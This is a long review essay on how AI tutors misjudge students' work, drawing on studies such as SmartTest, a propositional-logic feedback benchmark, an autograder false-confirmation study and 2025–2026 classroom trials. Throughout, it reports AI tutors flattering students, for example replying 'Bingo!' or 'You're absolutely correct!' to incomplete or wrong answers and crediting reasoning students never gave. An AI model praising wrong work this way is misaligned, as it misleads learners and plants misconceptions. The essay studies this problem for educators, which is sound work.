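In the first three cycles, students had to argue whether the prosecution could prove an offence in an invented case. They had to name each element of the offence, cite the law behind it and apply it to the facts, so an answer could be right in one part and wrong or missing in another. In the last two cycles, students instead answered a series of short questions in SmartTest, and by the fifth cycle the answers were only a few words long.

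The researchers also improved the instructions as they went, and from the third cycle on they minimized the randomness of GPT-4's replies. But 39% of conversations in the third cycle still contained an error, so the simpler questions probably explain more of the later improvement.

These percentages count whole conversations, so they aren't comparable with the 7% of individual messages that contained errors in Munich. The definition of an error was also broad. It included replies that praised a wrong or incomplete answer before giving the correct one, because a student might read the praise and skip the rest.

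SmartTest's approval sometimes had little to do with what the student had written. In one conversation it praised a student for a right answer and then asked how much a sentence falls if the offender pleads guilty at least 14 days before the trial. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to the praise. SmartTest replied "You're absolutely correct!" and gave the answer, 10%.

Both errors in the fifth cycle came from a question whose answer was two aims of sentencing, rehabilitation and specific deterrence (punishing offenders so that they themselves don't reoffend). Two students first answered "rehabilitation". SmartTest told them there was another aim, and when they added "deterrence", it replied "Bingo!", although the answer was incomplete without "specific". When students offered "deterrence" or "deterrence and rehabilitation" on their first attempt, SmartTest corrected them or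 asked them to try again. Alimardani and Jane had tried out many possible replies before the class, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence".

They later tested whether newer models would do better by replaying five conversations up to the point where GPT-4 had replied badly and having six newer OpenAI models write the next message. Each model, including the original GPT-4, got three attempts, which the researchers scored out of 5. On average, GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher than GPT-4, GPT-4.5 scored 1.9 higher, GPT-4 Turbo 1.3, o1 0.6 and o3-mini 0.1, while o1-mini scored 0.7 points lower.

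All six newer models beat GPT-4 on one of the conversations, but on each of the other four, at least one newer model did no better. The choice of conversations should have favoured the newer models, since GPT-4 had failed in all five. The three models that reason at length before answering (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini) did worst on average, and o3-mini's three scores on a single conversation differed by 3.5 points. The test covered only five conversations and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't predict how a current model would do. But it is a good reason to repeat the checks after every upgrade, because a newer model may fail on answers the old one judged correctly.

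In an end-of-semester survey, students most often named instant feedback as what they liked about SmartTest. But when 33 of them ranked three kinds of feedback, 17 put written feedback from their tutor first, even if it took a day or more. Nine chose SmartTest, and seven preferred the tutor to go through the answers in class. Of 44 students, 21 preferred to practise open-ended questions with a human, four preferred an AI, and the rest didn't mind. Still, 35 of 46 preferred SmartTest to having no practice questions. Technical faults interrupted some early sessions, which may have put some students off.

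Alimardani and Jane did not measure learning. Tutors also went over the correct answers with the class after each cycle, so a student whose wrong idea SmartTest had approved would have had another chance to correct it.

### Errors that students notice and errors that stay silent

The Munich statistics exam used the same version of GPT-4 as SmartTest, and the model again had the teachers' answers. Herklotz and colleagues found no errors in 13 of the exam's 38 tasks and no more than five in most of the rest. But two tasks, where GPT-4 read figures from the wrong table or treated the yes-or-no children variable as a count, had more than 30 errors each and together accounted for over a third of the total.

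A lecturer could catch errors that frequent by testing the tutor before the exam. If a tutor misjudges 45% of answers to a question, the chance of seeing no mistakes in ten trial answers is well under 1%. If it misjudges two answers in 70, the chance is about 75%. SmartTest's "deterrence" mistake was of this rarer kind.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students will probably notice from errors that "silently" put wrong concepts in their minds. Which kind an error is depends partly on the student. When GPT-4 rejected 0.3021 euros because the model answer used 30 cents, a confident student would have seen that the two were practically the same and felt annoyed. A student who was unsure of the answer could easily have concluded that they'd misunderstood the coefficient.

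Many of the silent errors, like GPT-4's account of Spearman's correlation, were incomplete rather than flatly false, and a lecturer would have explained the point differently. Herklotz and colleagues didn't measure learning either, but they surveyed students afterwards, and 93% of those who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful. That fits with most of the feedback being right, but we would also expect it if students had missed the errors.

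GPT-4's feedback also depended on how it had judged the answer. In the four tasks that the researchers analysed closely, students with full marks received much more praise and much less explanation of the underlying concepts than students with no marks. So a student whose wrong answer is judged correct probably misses the explanation as well as the correction.

### Approving wrong steps in a proof

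Propositional logic is a good subject for testing how well an AI judges students' work, because a computer can list every valid step from any point in a short proof. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, used this to build a benchmark of 10,836 pairs, each containing a student's next step and an AI's feedback on it. They started from 516 half-finished proofs in the records of a tutoring program for an American university course.

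The researchers sorted steps into three types. An optimal step brings the conclusion closer, a roundabout step is valid but brings it no closer, and a wrong step doesn't follow from the earlier statements. Suppose a student has to prove that the match is off, knowing that it's raining and that if it rains, the match is off. The conclusion follows at once. A roundabout step would be to rewrite the second statement as "either it isn't raining or the match is off", which is true but leaves just as much to do.

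In one wrong step from the benchmark, put into everyday terms, a student knows that a shop isn't both closed and with its lights on, and concludes that it is open with its lights on. But the shop could also be closed with its lights off. The AI's feedback began "Great job applying double negation here!"

Seven models gave feedback. Their instructions always included the optimal next step, and some versions also explained which rule produced it. The models almost never misjudged optimal steps, scoring between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but they did far worse on other steps.

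| Model | Rejected a valid but roundabout step | Approved a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |

The two columns need to be read together. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected few valid steps because it approved most steps, including 87% of the roundabout ones and 71% of the wrong ones. A student would learn very little from its approval. Llama 3.3 rejected almost any step that differed from the one in its instructions. GPT-4.1 was best at telling valid steps from wrong ones, but it still approved more than a quarter of the wrong steps and rejected well over a third of the valid ones.

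Giving the models more information about the solution hardly helped. It explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, while the choice of model explained over 95%. In one version, a model reviewed its own earlier feedback, as a teacher might review an assistant's, and often repeated the earlier mistake. On the shop example, the reviewer called the student's double negation "a good attempt" and only suggested trying another rule first.

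These rates probably overstate how often the models would approve a real student's mistakes. LLMs playing students wrote the steps, and each model judged the steps it had written. A model that makes a mistake in a proof seems likely to accept the same mistake when marking it. The ranking is also rough, because each model faced a different set of errors, and the researchers note that Llama's row is based on fewer than 50 cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but Yasir and colleagues' broad finding, that models recognise the expected step well and judge other steps poorly, matches what happened with SmartTest.

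They recommend leaving the judging to a program that can recognize every valid step, and using the LLM to talk to the student. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar tutor, which checks students' written proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics. Expert judges found that it wrongly rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (4%), partly because some students took unusual routes that its prover couldn't follow. It was worse at explaining mistakes. Only 61 of its 97 messages about a faulty step accurately described what was wrong, often because Lean's error message was about details much finer than anything the student had written.

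### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student can also reach the right answer by a method that doesn't work. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, give the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8, getting 3, and adding a minus sign because the question is full of negatives. The answer, −3, is correct. The same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is 3.

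The researchers looked at 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools. Students had explained their answers, and experts had labelled the explanations. Of these responses, 343 (1.6%) had the right answer but wrong reasoning. Two questions, the subtraction above and one on equivalent fractions, accounted for 71% of the 343.

T5-small, a small model the researchers trained for the task, caught 57% of the cases in a test set of 61. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, caught 84% and wrongly flagged 6% of the students whose reasoning was sound. Two Llama models caught about as many as Gemini but flagged between a third and nearly half of the sound explanations. Giving Gemini more time to think made it slightly worse overall.

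Because few students reach the right answer through bad reasoning, even a 6% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about 4.3 false alarms for each real case caught, but they seem to apply the 6% to every response, including wrong answers, where a flag would be justified. In 1,000 responses like theirs, about 600 students would have the right answer for good reasons and 16 for bad ones. Gemini would flag about 36 of the 600 and 13 or 14 of the 16, or closer to 2.6 false alarms for each catch. A teacher could perhaps tolerate that, but a tutor would create a new problem by telling 36 students that their good reasoning is faulty.

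In a further test on competition mathematics, Gemini caught 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. The solutions came from an AI rather than from students, but the gap suggests that a model is less likely to notice errors in the working when the final answer is correct.

The easiest remedy is to change the question, which doesn't require AI. If a teacher asks for (−5) − (−8) instead, the misconception will show in the student's answer. Imran and Bulathwela suggest that people writing questions check whether any common mistake gives the right answer. When a student's understanding is in doubt, they prefer asking a follow-up question to giving a verdict.

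### Testing whether a tutor agrees with mistakes

A model that solves every problem correctly can still approve a student's wrong solution, so a school choosing a tutor also needs to test it on incorrect student work.

A single accuracy score can hide how a tutor misjudges students' work. In the Eedi data, a program that took every right answer as proof of understanding would be correct for about 97% of students who answered correctly, but it would miss every case of faulty reasoning among them. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), a study of an AI that graded university programming exercises, human tutors changed the AI's score on 95 of 277 solutions. That total combines scores that were too generous with scores that were too harsh, which affect students differently. Studies should report the rate of approving wrong work separately from the rate of rejecting right work, as in the logic benchmark.

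The test should also include the kinds of answers that SmartTest handled badly, such as half-right answers, answers spread over two messages and replies that don't address the question. Yasir and colleagues' benchmark covers single steps, so it can't measure how a tutor responds to a student who argues for a mistake. Some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey had seen models accept the mistake in that situation. Alimardani and Jane want each discipline to write its own tests and keep them private so that developers can't train models on the questions.

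Instructions to encourage or praise students could plausibly make a tutor more likely to confirm incorrect work. SmartTest was told to "be positive, encouraging, and funny", and GPT-4 was told to use consistently positive, motivating language on the platform in Munich. In the logic benchmark, the models had to acknowledge what the student had done correctly before mentioning errors, and Yasir and colleagues found that they often gave the praise and left out the errors. None of the three studies compared these instructions with neutral wording, which would be an easy experiment to run.

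### What false confirmation does to learning

The best evidence on learning comes from an older and much simpler kind of AI. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) examines a grader used in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. Li, the lead researcher, later planted errors in the statistics chatbot, and the grader study is also part of her dissertation. Students read a few lines of Python and described in plain English what the code did. The grader marked each description right or wrong based on its words and word pairs. It was about 87% accurate, roughly as good as the course's teaching assistants.

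After exclusions, 36 students took part in an online survey and 29 in interviews, where they explained their thinking aloud. Each student first answered six or eight practice questions. The researchers fixed the marks on four of these, two always "right" and two always "wrong" whatever the student wrote, so that everyone had a chance of seeing errors. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions without feedback. For example, a question about numbers below some limit might become one about numbers above it. They earned 25 cents for each correct answer in this second round.

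After every practice answer, students also saw some correct sample answers, and sometimes a diagram of the code, whether their own answer was marked right or wrong. A student whose wrong answer was marked right could therefore discover the mistake on the same screen.

The table gives the estimated chance of answering the altered question correctly.

| Practice answer | Mark | Interviews | Online survey |
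|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right (false confirmation) | 29% | 16% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong (false rejection) | 62% | 36% |

False confirmation lowered students' chances of answering correctly in both settings. Of the 91 wrong answers that followed a false confirmation, 55 repeated the practice mistake or added more mistakes. In most of the others, students had improved their answer without fixing everything, or had given an answer that fitted the practice version of the question.

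False rejection made no clear difference in the interviews, but in the survey students lost about 31 points after a false rejection, compared with 21 after a false confirmation. The 31-point figure comes from only 19 cases. The researchers still consider false confirmation the more serious mistake, because in all but one of the 23 cases where a student went from a right answer to a wrong one after a false rejection, the student still understood the code. Most of these students had reworded their description and made it too vague. One decided there was no need to say which list the numbers came from, and lost the mark next time for leaving it out.

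That argument is convincing if the aim is for students to understand code, but a student sitting an exam that demands precise wording would still lose the mark. The difference between the two settings also suggests that a false rejection does less harm when students have to explain why they think they are right, as the interviewees did, though Li and colleagues didn't test this directly.

The study was quasi-experimental because researchers can't randomly assign students to write wrong answers. Li and colleagues adjusted for factors including question difficulty and student confidence, but students who write wrong answers may differ in ways they didn't measure. The test came minutes after practice, and the altered questions were very similar to the originals.

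### Why students don't notice

In the interviews, students recognised that their answer was wrong an estimated 73% of the time when the grader marked it wrong, and 37% of the time when it marked it right. In the survey, the estimates were 75% and 20%.

Part of the reason is that students spend less time on the feedback when they are told they are right. Survey participants spent about five seconds on the feedback when a wrong answer was marked wrong, and about 1.4 seconds less when it was marked right. One interviewee said they usually skipped the sample answers when marked right, and that if they had done so this time, their reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

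Time explains only part of the difference, because among students who spent equally long on the feedback, those whose wrong answers had been marked right were still less likely to admit a mistake. Many compared their answer with the samples and decided that it was "similar" when only the wording was alike. SmartTest tends to praise a wrong answer and then give the correct one, and Alimardani and Jane worried that students would hear the praise and miss the correction. In Illinois, students who had been told they were right often missed their mistakes even with the correct answers in front of them.

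Trusting a false confirmation can be reasonable, because it agrees with what the student already believes and, as with the statistics chatbot, people mostly check what contradicts them. Suppose a student is 80% sure of an answer, and the grader marks both right and wrong answers correctly 87% of the time. If it marks the answer right, the student can reasonably become 96% sure. If it marks the answer wrong, their confidence should fall to about 37%, which is a good reason to look again. A student with limited time can therefore sensibly check only the answers marked wrong, so false rejections will get some scrutiny and false confirmations almost none.

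More confident students should be easier to mislead. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course noticed 18% of false confirmations, compared with 28% for the others. Their chance of getting the altered question right also fell more, from 45% to 19%, compared with 24% to 11% for the others. Part of that difference may be because the others started lower. These results are compatible with Steinbach and colleagues' finding that people who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. Knowing the subject helps students spot an AI's mistake, but strong students who have made a mistake are likely to be sure of their answer.

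The weakest interviewee got every question wrong and accepted all of the grader's feedback because they had no way to judge it. Learning that an answer was wrong didn't help much, since the student couldn't follow the sample answers.

Students' reports are a poor guide to how often tutors accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues' participants guessed that the grader wrongly passed about 10% of answers and wrongly failed about 30% or more. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students mentioned ten tutor mistakes, five by the tutor they saw as human and five by the one they saw as AI. Four were correct answers marked as incorrect, and the others were problems that were too easy and questions that the tutor had misunderstood or answered wrongly. Nobody mentioned a wrong answer that the tutor had accepted. This may never have happened, but a student whose wrong answer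 was accepted would probably not have known.

### Choosing which mistake to risk

A grader that accepts fewer wrong answers usually rejects more correct ones. Li and colleagues advise tolerating more false rejections in practice work, where marks matter little and students can dispute a rejection. The instructors of the Illinois course had instead favored fewer false rejections, because students' complaints about them were easy to see and the harm from false confirmations wasn't.

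Teacher review may not correct unfair AI marks. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes a study in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score that supposedly came from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was unfairly low, teachers were more likely to let it stand if it was labelled as the AI's. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

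Li and colleagues also suggest that praise should be specific, so a grader marking an answer right would have to say which words met which requirement. A student told that their answer clearly names the list could then reread it and find that it doesn't. An LLM can easily write such comments, but it may credit the student with reasoning they never gave. One Wollongong student, asked whether schizophrenia had influenced a defendant's behaviour, wrote only that the condition was ongoing and so present at the time. SmartTest replied "Absolutely correct!" and then added the missing link, that voices had convinced the defendant her neighbour was evil. A student reading the reply quickly would assume they had made that link themselves.

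## Classroom trials of more accurate tutors, and what accuracy did not fix

An AI tutor should misjudge students' work less often when it doesn't have to diagnose the work itself. Eedi, a British maths platform, asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a common misconception, so a wrong answer shows what the student has probably misunderstood. In a 2025 trial of LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, Eedi gave the model the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception. Human tutors checked every message before students saw it. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with human tutors alone.

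Trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary lessons, where nobody checked each message before students saw it. Their results range from a gain of 0.26 SD to a loss of 0.37 SD, and most of the researchers did not report how often the tutor was wrong.

### LearnLM with a human tutor checking

The LearnLM trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five schools that used the Eedi platform for an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. Whenever a tutored student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Students saw the same screen in both cases, but they knew tutors might use AI.

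The human tutors could send, edit or replace each of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. They sent 74.4% unchanged and another 2% after editing one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji.

The count of five factual errors comes from a later review of the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it leaves out any mistake a tutor overlooked and sent. If 1% of the 2,691 unedited drafts also contained an error, that would add 27 errors, and the overall rate would still be below 1%. The rate for GPT-4 in Munich was 7%, although the Munich researchers defined errors more broadly.

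Tutors made many more edits for other reasons. About 410 changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described students who already had the right answer and wanted to move on, but LearnLM asked them to explain how they got it. Nearly a fifth of the edits changed the tone.

The table shows how often students answered correctly after each kind of help, along with the result of guessing at random.

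| Question after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

The researchers count a misconception as resolved if the student gets any remaining question in the unit right, which is an easy standard to meet. A student has one more try at the original question, with three options left, and then two tries at a new question with four options. The chance of guessing wrong every time is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3, or one in three, so a student who learned nothing would still pass two times in three by guessing. The 0.5-point gap between LearnLM and the human tutors on this measure is negligible.

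The question from the next unit is a better test, because students answer it before getting any help with it. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better than those tutored by a human, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutors. They are much surer that it was better than written hints, where the difference was 10 points.

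Even this question doesn't test lasting learning. Eedi's units come in sequences of five that build on one another, so the next question is on related material and may follow within minutes. Students in the tutoring group also switched between human tutors and LearnLM from one session to the next, so the trial can't show the effect of spending months with either. Three of the five tutors interviewed said that supervising LearnLM taught them something about teaching. If they used those ideas in their own sessions, the comparison would understate LearnLM's advantage. The researchers recommend keeping each student with one kind of support for several months and using standardised tests from outside the platform.

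No group received LearnLM's drafts unchecked, so the trial doesn't show how much the checking helped. Removing the factual errors probably made little difference. The width of the published intervals suggests there were roughly 400 LearnLM sessions. If all five errors had reached students, and each had made a student miss the next question, the success rate would have been about one percentage point lower. The edits to pace could have mattered more, since they affected far more messages and a frustrated student may stop trying.

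The researchers also doubt that the results would carry over to subjects such as history and literature, where fewer questions have a single right answer and a known set of mistakes.

### A tutor that students rarely asked

In the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, no human checked each message, and students had to start most conversations themselves. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* on two school years of the trial in 18 Hamilton County middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

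Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their maths scores rose by an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The estimated gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, focuses on a larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*: the 0.14 SD estimated for a full year of active participation. Students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, so the main estimate includes many who were no longer using the program. The 0.14 figure adjusts for this by assuming that students benefit only while they attend. If students keep some of the benefit after leaving, the figure is too high. Both figures measure the combined effect of practice and the AI tutor,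 so neither isolates the effect of Khanmigo.

Using second-year data, Oreopoulos and Low could match students' messages to their exercises. Of the 563 students in these records, 96% had messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. The table shows what their messages contained.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
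| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Students whose scores rose most had mastered more skills in the exercises. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, how often students chatted with Khanmigo was unrelated to their gains. Motivated students may do more of everything, so this comparison doesn't prove that the tutor was useless, but it fits the researchers' view that practice produced most of the gain.

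The main text gives no error rate for Khanmigo, so the effect of its mistakes has to be estimated from how often students used it. If it was wrong in 7% of its replies, as GPT-4 was in Munich, a typical conversation of about three replies would contain an error one time in five. Students messaged Khanmigo in only a sixth of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, so they would have seen an error in roughly 3 of every 100 such sessions. A few long conversations would raise that figure, and a more accurate model would lower it.

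Such rare errors are unlikely to have cancelled a large benefit. But students used Khanmigo little, which also limited the harm its errors could do, so the trial is not good evidence that those errors are harmless.

Errors could have contributed to the low use, if students who got a bad reply stopped asking. Oreopoulos and Low instead point to a general reluctance to seek help, especially among struggling students. In their records, students didn't send noticeably more messages after Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically in January 2026, which is weak evidence that the interface wasn't the problem. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

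Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), elementary school pupils used an AI literacy program either independently or with an in-person tutor. According to LA School Report, pupils in what is probably the same study averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. Human support increased use, but Oreopoulos and Low note that it didn't raise achievement.

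### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Students used the AI much more in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini that asks questions before giving solutions. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

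Teachers were to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then discussed the work with the class. They also wrote the opening prompts and walked around the room to help. Classes averaged about 15 hours of use, and 69% of students reached 12 hours.

Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test that an outside company wrote and scored. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Without adjusting for earlier scores, the estimate is 0.22 SD, which could be due to chance.

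The benefit also varied with grade and starting maths level. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did 0.08 SD worse than their control classes. Across the two grades combined, students who started out stronger in maths gained more. Based on the published estimates, a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

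Undetected errors would produce this pattern, because weaker students find mistakes harder to spot. But many educational technologies help stronger students more, and the researchers suspect that motivation, digital skills and reading are the reasons. Their data give little support for reading, since scores on an English reading test didn't predict how much students benefited.

The researchers analysed 113,344 messages and found that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2.1%. Students mainly wanted a solution in 5% of the conversations, weighted by length. Students in the Turkish trial used GPT Base very differently.

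The analysis classified messages by topic, by what students wanted and by how Gemini taught, but not by whether Gemini was right. The classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, which are much stronger at mathematics than the GPT-4 of 2023, so errors were probably uncommon. Teachers could also correct mistakes during class discussion. The researchers couldn't have traced any errors to exam results, because students shared devices and the transcripts weren't linked to individual scores.

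A teacher who spends two months planning lessons around Gemini may also teach differently. The control teachers received the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain, but the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini's replies from the effects of the lesson plan, the pair work or the novelty of tablets.

### Lower grades at an American university

The worst result of 2026 came from the University of Maryland, which was preparing to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students. The provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it first, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). (The fraction experiments described earlier were by a different Liu.) In autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, while the others taught the same courses without it. The subjects included English, maths,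 biology and social science.

In "The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring..." (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. The drop is nearly twice the exam loss in the Turkish trial (0.20 SD), but final grades and unaided exams measure different things. A final grade may include coursework that students did with AI, and it depends on who is marking. With only 15 professors in each group, a few strict markers could make a noticeable difference.

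Barshay writes that the assistant undermined students' engagement. It is unclear how often the assistant was wrong. Even one that was always right could do this if students stopped doing the reading or paid less attention. Wrong explanations could also lower grades directly or make students give up on a course. Grades would be lower in either case, so course records alone could not identify the cause.

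Liu's other study, of a maths practice website called Goblins, was more encouraging. About half of 6,000 middle school students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week on it, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-wide or similar year-end test than comparable students who used it less. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, since more motivated students may have used it more. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their teacher, which Liu thinks made them want to use the site. Even so, only 6% of students used it for half an hour a week.

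### Tutors compared with the same material without AI

Trials that give everyone the same material come closer to measuring what the AI itself adds. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a passage from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

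Students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those without, or about 6% more marks. Those who had the tutor from the start did best, at 0.34 SD above the text-only group, although the researchers had expected students to learn more if they read first. The group that read first scored 0.13 SD above the text-only group, which could be chance. These students sent a burst of longer messages as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with constant access used it gradually.

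This result is some evidence against Li's suggestion that students should learn the basics before using a chatbot, though the difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant. Li was concerned about mistakes, and Fischer and colleagues' students were better protected from them. Their tutor used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the course text and gives them to the model along with the student's question. That should reduce errors, although having the teachers' answers didn't prevent them in Munich or Wollongong. Students also had the textbook open beside the chat, so they could quickly check the tutor's replies.

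The tutor helped students more if they had scored lower on an earlier test, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. If its errors had often misled beginners, those students should have gained less. But the experiment didn't vary accuracy. Both tutor groups used the same chatbot, so a difference in reliability can't explain their different results.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in the Tennessee district that had used Khanmigo. Over 6,000 middle school students spent one maths lesson on NUMI, a practice platform built for the study. All of them had videos, exercises and immediate feedback. After a mistake, some students saw a worked solution, while others worked through the problem with an AI tutor that avoided giving the answer.

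The researchers also randomly assigned some students to a "mastery condition", which required them to get three answers in a row right before moving on. They hoped this would give students a reason to understand their mistakes. A week later, students answered questions on both the topic they had practised and one they hadn't.

The AI tutor slowed students down. Without the mastery rule, those with the tutor completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. But students with the tutor were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, especially under the mastery rule.

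| Comparison | During practice | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery rule, no AI | 29 points more students got three in a row | No clear gain |
| AI tutor, no mastery rule | Fewer questions, more time | No clear gain |
| AI tutor added to the mastery rule | Better recovery from mistakes | About 3 points higher on the first practised exercise |

The 3-point gain was only marginally significant. It was roughly as large as the benefit of practice, which was about 4 points, measured as how much better students with neither the AI nor the mastery rule did on the first practised exercise than on the matching question they hadn't practised. The AI made essentially no difference on the unpractised question, which is consistent with the gain coming from the lesson.

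Oreopoulos and colleagues list no outcome that measures whether the tutor's replies were right. But both groups used the same platform, so the 3-point gain is the net effect of the tutor's help and any harm from its errors. A gain that small could come from a tutor that helped a little and made no mistakes, or from one that helped more but sometimes misled students.

The fence experiment by Asher and colleagues gives a clearer reason to think that accuracy isn't enough. Two groups received replies from the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the correct equation in both cases. The group that read a personalised explanation of each error did no better than people who read a standard explanation. The other group worked through questions with the tutor, resolved 64% of their errors in the conversation, and did better on the test than either explanation group. The model's accuracy may have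 differed somewhat between the two tasks, but the groups differed more in what students had to do.

That tutor started a conversation after each answer, so participants didn't have to ask for help as they did with Khanmigo. The session took nearly twice as long, but participants found it more interesting and less frustrating. They were paid adults, and students in a daily maths lesson might lose patience sooner, as some did with LearnLM.

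### Less time on problems a chatbot can answer

Students can also use chatbots that their school didn't provide. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform that over four million students use each year. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move things on the screen.

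After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students spent less time on word problems than the trend for graph problems would predict. Over eleven quarters, this relative drop reached 27% in college courses, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change in grade 5. In separate records from a college placement test, students also answered word problems faster, but only when the test was unsupervised.

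Students also did worse on word problems in supervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 6,698 answers to questions that the test had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a problem right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 44%.

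In unsupervised tests, the odds instead rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% starting point to about 74%. This is strong indirect evidence about errors, because it suggests that the help students were getting was mostly right. They seem to have done better with accurate answers in front of them and worse without them, which also happened in the fraction experiments with GPT-5.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the learning records and placement tests came from different samples, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. Word problems and graph problems also test different skills, and something other than AI, such as weaker reading, could have lowered scores on one kind of problem. Weaker reading would less easily explain the higher scores on unsupervised tests. Chatbot errors may also have contributed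 to the lower scores, especially in 2023, when chatbots made more of them.

### Telling errors from low use and lost effort

None of these trials deliberately varied the tutor's accuracy, so researchers have to infer whether errors mattered by looking for the patterns they would expect under each explanation of the results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Low use | Few messages, and gains close to those from practice without AI | Khanmigo in Tennessee fits well |
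| Lost effort | Less time on problems, and lower unaided scores even where the AI is right | The ALEKS records fit well, and Barshay's account of Maryland fits loosely |
| Errors | Losses on the questions the AI gets wrong, and the AI's own wrong answers reappearing in the exam | The Turkish trial tested only the first prediction, and found a small, uncertain effect |

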